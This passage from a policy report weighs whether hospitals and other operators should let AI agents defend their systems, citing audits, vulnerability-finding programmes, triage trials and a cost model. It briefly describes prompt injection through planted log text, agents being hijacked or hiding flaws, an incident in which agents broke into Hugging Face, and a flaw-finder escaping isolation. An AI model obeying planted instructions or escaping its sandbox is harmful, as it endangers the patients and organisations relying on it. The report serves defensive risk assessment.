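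The White House has separately obtained voluntary commitments from the largest companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check against.

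The accord covers AI security tools only indirectly. Several of the six companies make models that security agents run on, so a hospital might benefit if the audits improve those models. But the six don't include CrowdStrike or Omnilert, which sells the gun detector.

### Are ethical duties as specific as security duties?

The voluntary guidance covers security in more detail than ethics. The 2023 guidelines recommend that providers publish hashes of their model files, but they mention ethical requirements only as one consideration in design and place tests for safety and fairness outside their scope. The guidance on agents contains dozens of precise security measures, but its only recommendation on fairness is that operators watch for "indicators of bias". It also recommends that organisations assign responsibility for an agent's errors. NIST's profile covers privacy but leaves matters beyond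 cybersecurity to NIST's other frameworks.

EU law is different. It often asks for "appropriate" security, but gives individuals some fairly precise rights. A night nurse who wants to challenge the tool that locked her out would find the following:

| Question | Voluntary guidance on AI security | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| What may the tool reach? | Short-lived credentials, a separate identity and only the access it needs | Appropriate controls, and only the personal data it needs |
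| How must the vendor test it? | Red teaming and trials in a sandbox | Appropriate accuracy and resistance to attack, if the tool is high-risk |
| Does it treat night staff fairly? | Watch for signs of bias | If high-risk, check the training data for bias and, when appropriate, report performance for particular groups |
| Must the hospital tell staff about it? | Explain to users how their data might be used | Yes, under the GDPR, and before use if it is a high-risk tool at work |
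| Can she contest the result? | Someone should be responsible for errors | Yes, for significant decisions made solely by machine |

The strongest fairness requirements apply only to high-risk tools, and an ordinary login detector may not qualify. The AI Act also requires makers of high-risk tools to help the people overseeing them stay alert to automation bias, which is unusually specific for a law. But that duty begins in December 2027 at the earliest, and experiments give only limited guidance on how to meet it.

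None of these laws or guidelines sets a maximum false positive rate. A single limit would make little sense, because the harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy and the measures used. This helps only if the measures show buyers what they need to know, which overall accuracy doesn't do when attacks are rare.

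## Should AI agents defend important systems?

Laws and official guidance mostly let a hospital or a water company decide whether to use an AI agent to defend its systems. The main argument for using one is that AI agents now find enormous numbers of software flaws, far more than people have fixed.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, produced the most independent figures with its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours, searching real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and, according to CyberScoop, patched 11 of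 the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, the language of much operating-system code.

These totals combine the results of several systems, but a buyer would get only one. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom had competed, attribute most of the difference in scores to whether a system kept running. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have brought down two strong entries. After a third system's main scheduler ran out of memory, the system produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw and nothing else. Most teams got over 75% of their patches right, but two managed only 31.7% and 23.3%. The organisers could check each patch against attacks from all seven teams, which a hospital could not do.

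In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft early use of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and had reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic expected many more patches, because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it is made public.

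By November the gap was still wide. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of those reports without an outside check, so some are probably mistaken. A released patch protects only people who install it.

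Some of the published flaws were in security tools. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, had serious flaws in the code that unpacks compressed files, and so did Symantec's products in 2016.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, doubts some of these figures. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that he found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared the severity ratings of flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. Anthropic does have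 a reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could exploit them. It publishes a hash of each finding so that outsiders can later check that it didn't alter the details.

Maintainers' experiences differ a lot. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities at all. In *Myths in R2Land*, the developer pancake (2026) says he received 372 reports about radare2, a tool for analysing programs, and spotted no false positives. But he maintains radare2 mostly alone, as a hobby, and at an hour per report he would need more than nine working weeks to handle them.

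OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a similar gap. *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, while software had judged more than 500,000 fixed. OpenAI put the larger number in its headline graphic. For open-source projects, OpenAI works with Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's competition. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes hundreds of issues and dozens of merged patches across 19 projects. Engineers checked every finding by hand before a maintainer saw it, because the models produce many false positives.

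Organisations that fix their own code can resolve security issues faster. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mozilla had more than 100 developers working on Firefox. A hospital that buys its software has to wait for its suppliers to fix it.

Most of these numbers, apart from DARPA's, come from companies that sell the tools. Anthropic sells Claude Security and OpenAI sells Codex Security. OpenAI also supplies models to security vendors, including CrowdStrike and Darktrace, for use in their products.

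### Analysts who work with AI

Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its Security Copilot assistant with 149 novice analysts, who were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate with it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that the trial was unblinded. The survey also describes 45 analysts who used GPT-4 over ten months, mostly to make sense of what they were seeing and seldom to make important decisions.

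A later Microsoft trial tested the Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts suspicious emails that employees report and automatically closes the reports it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 professional analysts 25 emails each. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and a control group had no AI help. Bono then calculated what would happen if analysts read only the emails that the agent called malicious.

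If the agent made no mistakes, analysts using it would catch 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the figure fell to 3.1 times. Most of the gain came from shortening the queue.

Bono also planted wrong verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. Bono takes this as support for closing such emails without review, since analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. But the analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had missed. If 5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong, as Bono told the analysts to expect, 100 closed emails would include five attacks, and reviewing all 100 would catch two or three. At two minutes per email, the review would take a little over three hours, which a hospital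 might well think worthwhile.

Letting an AI agent close security alerts can be risky. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), researchers let a language model close intrusion alerts during two-day runs that included harmless surprises such as a reorganisation. The model cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed a real attack.

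An easier test gave a better result. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real attacks in a set of 100 alerts and wrongly flagged four of the 50 harmless ones. If it did as well on alerts from the hospital's detector, which raises about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, it would keep the 10 real ones and cut the false ones to 80. But on a second set of alerts, it missed one of only five real attacks. A buyer can't tell from these tests which result to expect on its own network.

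### Three positions

The AI Now Institute advises against using AI agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. Its main reason is that language models can't reliably separate instructions from untrusted data, a weakness that Friendly Fire exploited. It believes that this weakness comes from the models' design and that limiting an agent's autonomy therefore reduces the problem without removing it. It doesn't expect human oversight to solve the rest, since people under time pressure approve requests without thinking. The advice also covers agents whose output informs security decisions, so it would apply even to a tool that only reads logs and gives advice.

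On July 24, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called the incident a reason for stronger controls. It still thinks that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders who use them appropriately. It advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses, get a person's approval for high-impact actions, be able to reverse what an agent does, and give agents more autonomy only as assurance improves. Its earlier guidance limits unsupervised actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

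The Directorate doesn't say what evidence would justify giving an agent more autonomy. Six months without an incident would show only that the agent copes with ordinary days, though a hospital might treat them as assurance. If nobody planted text in the agent's logs in that time, the hospital would have learned almost nothing about how it handles an attack.

AI companies argue that defenders need to move quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) predicts that attackers will use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, and says trusted defenders should have strong models first. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Glasswing, saying it expected many companies to develop models like Mythos Preview soon. In May it admitted that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*,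 from the think tank IAPS, adds that attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders and face fewer barriers.

There is some evidence for this urgency. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) reports that Google researchers documented the first confirmed case of attackers using an AI-written exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It also describes two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. One team found them in August with an OpenAI model, and another found them independently days later with a Google model. If two teams of defenders can do this, attackers with similar models can probably find such flaws too.

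### Does a weakness in the model rule out safe use?

AI Now bases its argument on the well-supported claim that someone who controls what an agent reads can sometimes control what it does. But concluding that nobody should use agents for defence also requires assuming that a hijacked agent could do serious damage wherever it runs. An agent with a hospital's administrator password could, but one that searches a copy of some source code on a machine with no passwords and no network connection could do much less. Analysts have relied on isolation for years to run malware in sandboxes.

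Isolation can't stop planted text from making an agent overlook a flaw, and AI Now is right to worry about people who rely on the agent's output. But staff can catch an invented flaw more easily than a missed one. In DARPA's competition, the systems could prove a flaw by supplying an input that crashed the program, which anyone can run again. That proof would be hard for a hijacked agent to fake. The agent could still hide a flaw, but the hospital would be no worse off than without it, as long as the hospital kept its other checks.

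AI Now's argument is much stronger against an agent that responds to intrusions. That agent has to read what the attacker wrote, decide what it means and change live systems, and it would be useless if it lost any of these abilities. Bono's trial also supports the warning about oversight, at least when the tool wrongly reports no problem.

AI Now wants governments to reconsider using AI agents to defend important systems until they can fully account for the risks. Few security tools would pass that test. A flaw in Symantec's antivirus could let an attacker in through an unopened email, and a CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers, but organisations kept using such products because the alternative seemed worse. Organisations should likewise compare an AI agent with whatever they would otherwise do.

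### Does a stronger attacker make a defensive agent worthwhile?

Let A be the yearly loss an organisation expects from attacks, r the share of it that an agent would prevent, H the expected harm from the agent's own mistakes and hijackings, and K the cost of running it. The agent is worth having when

r·A > H + K.

Suppose A is $1 million, r is 10%, H is $50,000 and K is $30,000. The agent prevents $100,000 of losses and costs $80,000, so it is just worth having, with a net gain of $20,000. If attackers get better AI and A doubles, the agent prevents $200,000 and the net gain rises to $120,000, so the companies' argument works with these numbers. But the same attackers could use their AI to hijack the agent. If that raises H to $200,000, the organisation loses $30,000 a year by using the agent.

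Attackers' use of AI is therefore a good argument for defensive tools whose H stays small however skilled the attacker is, such as an isolated flaw-finder. It is a weaker argument for agents that attackers can reach and that hold valuable access, so it doesn't show that every defensive use is worthwhile.

The value of r also matters, because finding flaws prevents losses only if someone fixes them, as OpenAI says of vulnerability reports. An unfixed finding can add to the danger. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, leaving maintainers less time to release a fix. CSIS, a Washington think tank, is optimistic about AI in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* but warns that it "will not automatically bolster defenders".

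The companies argue for speed, but their instructions to customers are more cautious. OpenAI advises running security work in controlled environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. It has also loosened the restrictions on the models it gives to approved defenders. In its own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for advanced hacking work, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders need a model that will do this work, but if an attacker hijacked it, it would probably refuse fewer of the attacker's requests too.

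### Three deployments compared

| | Assistant that only advises | Isolated flaw-finder | Agent that changes live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best measured benefit | Novices worked 25.9% faster | 43 of 63 planted flaws patched | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails caught per analyst minute |
| Worst plausible outcome | Staff dismiss a real intrusion | The agent escapes, or a list of unfixed flaws leaks | An attacker takes control, or patients' care stops |
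| What staff can undo | They can correct the advice, but can't recover stolen data | They can delete the copy, but can't recall a leaked list | They can unlock an account, but can't undo a delayed treatment |

The assistant's harm comes from people trusting it. A hospital can limit this by letting the assistant rank alerts but not close them, and by having analysts regularly check some of the lowest-ranked ones. This saves less time, because most of the gain in Bono's trial came from emails that analysts never had to read.

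The isolated flaw-finder is the easiest of the three to justify. Its findings are easy to check, and its mistakes mostly stay inside a copy that staff can throw away. It suits a software company better than a hospital, because the company can fix the flaws it finds. Even then, a team that can fix 20 flaws a week gains little from finding 200 unless it can pick out the worst 20. That is harder with Claude, which tends to rate flaws as more severe than maintainers do.

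The live agent's 6.5 comes from closing reports about emails, a mild action, so it is weak evidence about locking accounts or changing servers, where the danger is greater. The Directorate's test of reversibility helps, but it should apply to the effects of an action as well as to the command. Staff can unlock a doctor's account in a minute, but by then a patient may have missed a drug. An intruder could also exploit a reversible action by planting signs of an attack that make the agent lock out the whole emergency department. Requiring a person's approval for more than, say, three account locks an hour would contain this, provided that a program separate from the agent enforces the limit.

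Speed is the best reason to let an agent act alone, since an intruder may start encrypting files while the analysts are asleep. But many fast responses don't need a language model. An ordinary program can disconnect any computer that starts encrypting hundreds of files, and no message in a log can stop it from doing so. A hospital that already has such programs should judge an agent only by the protection it adds to them.
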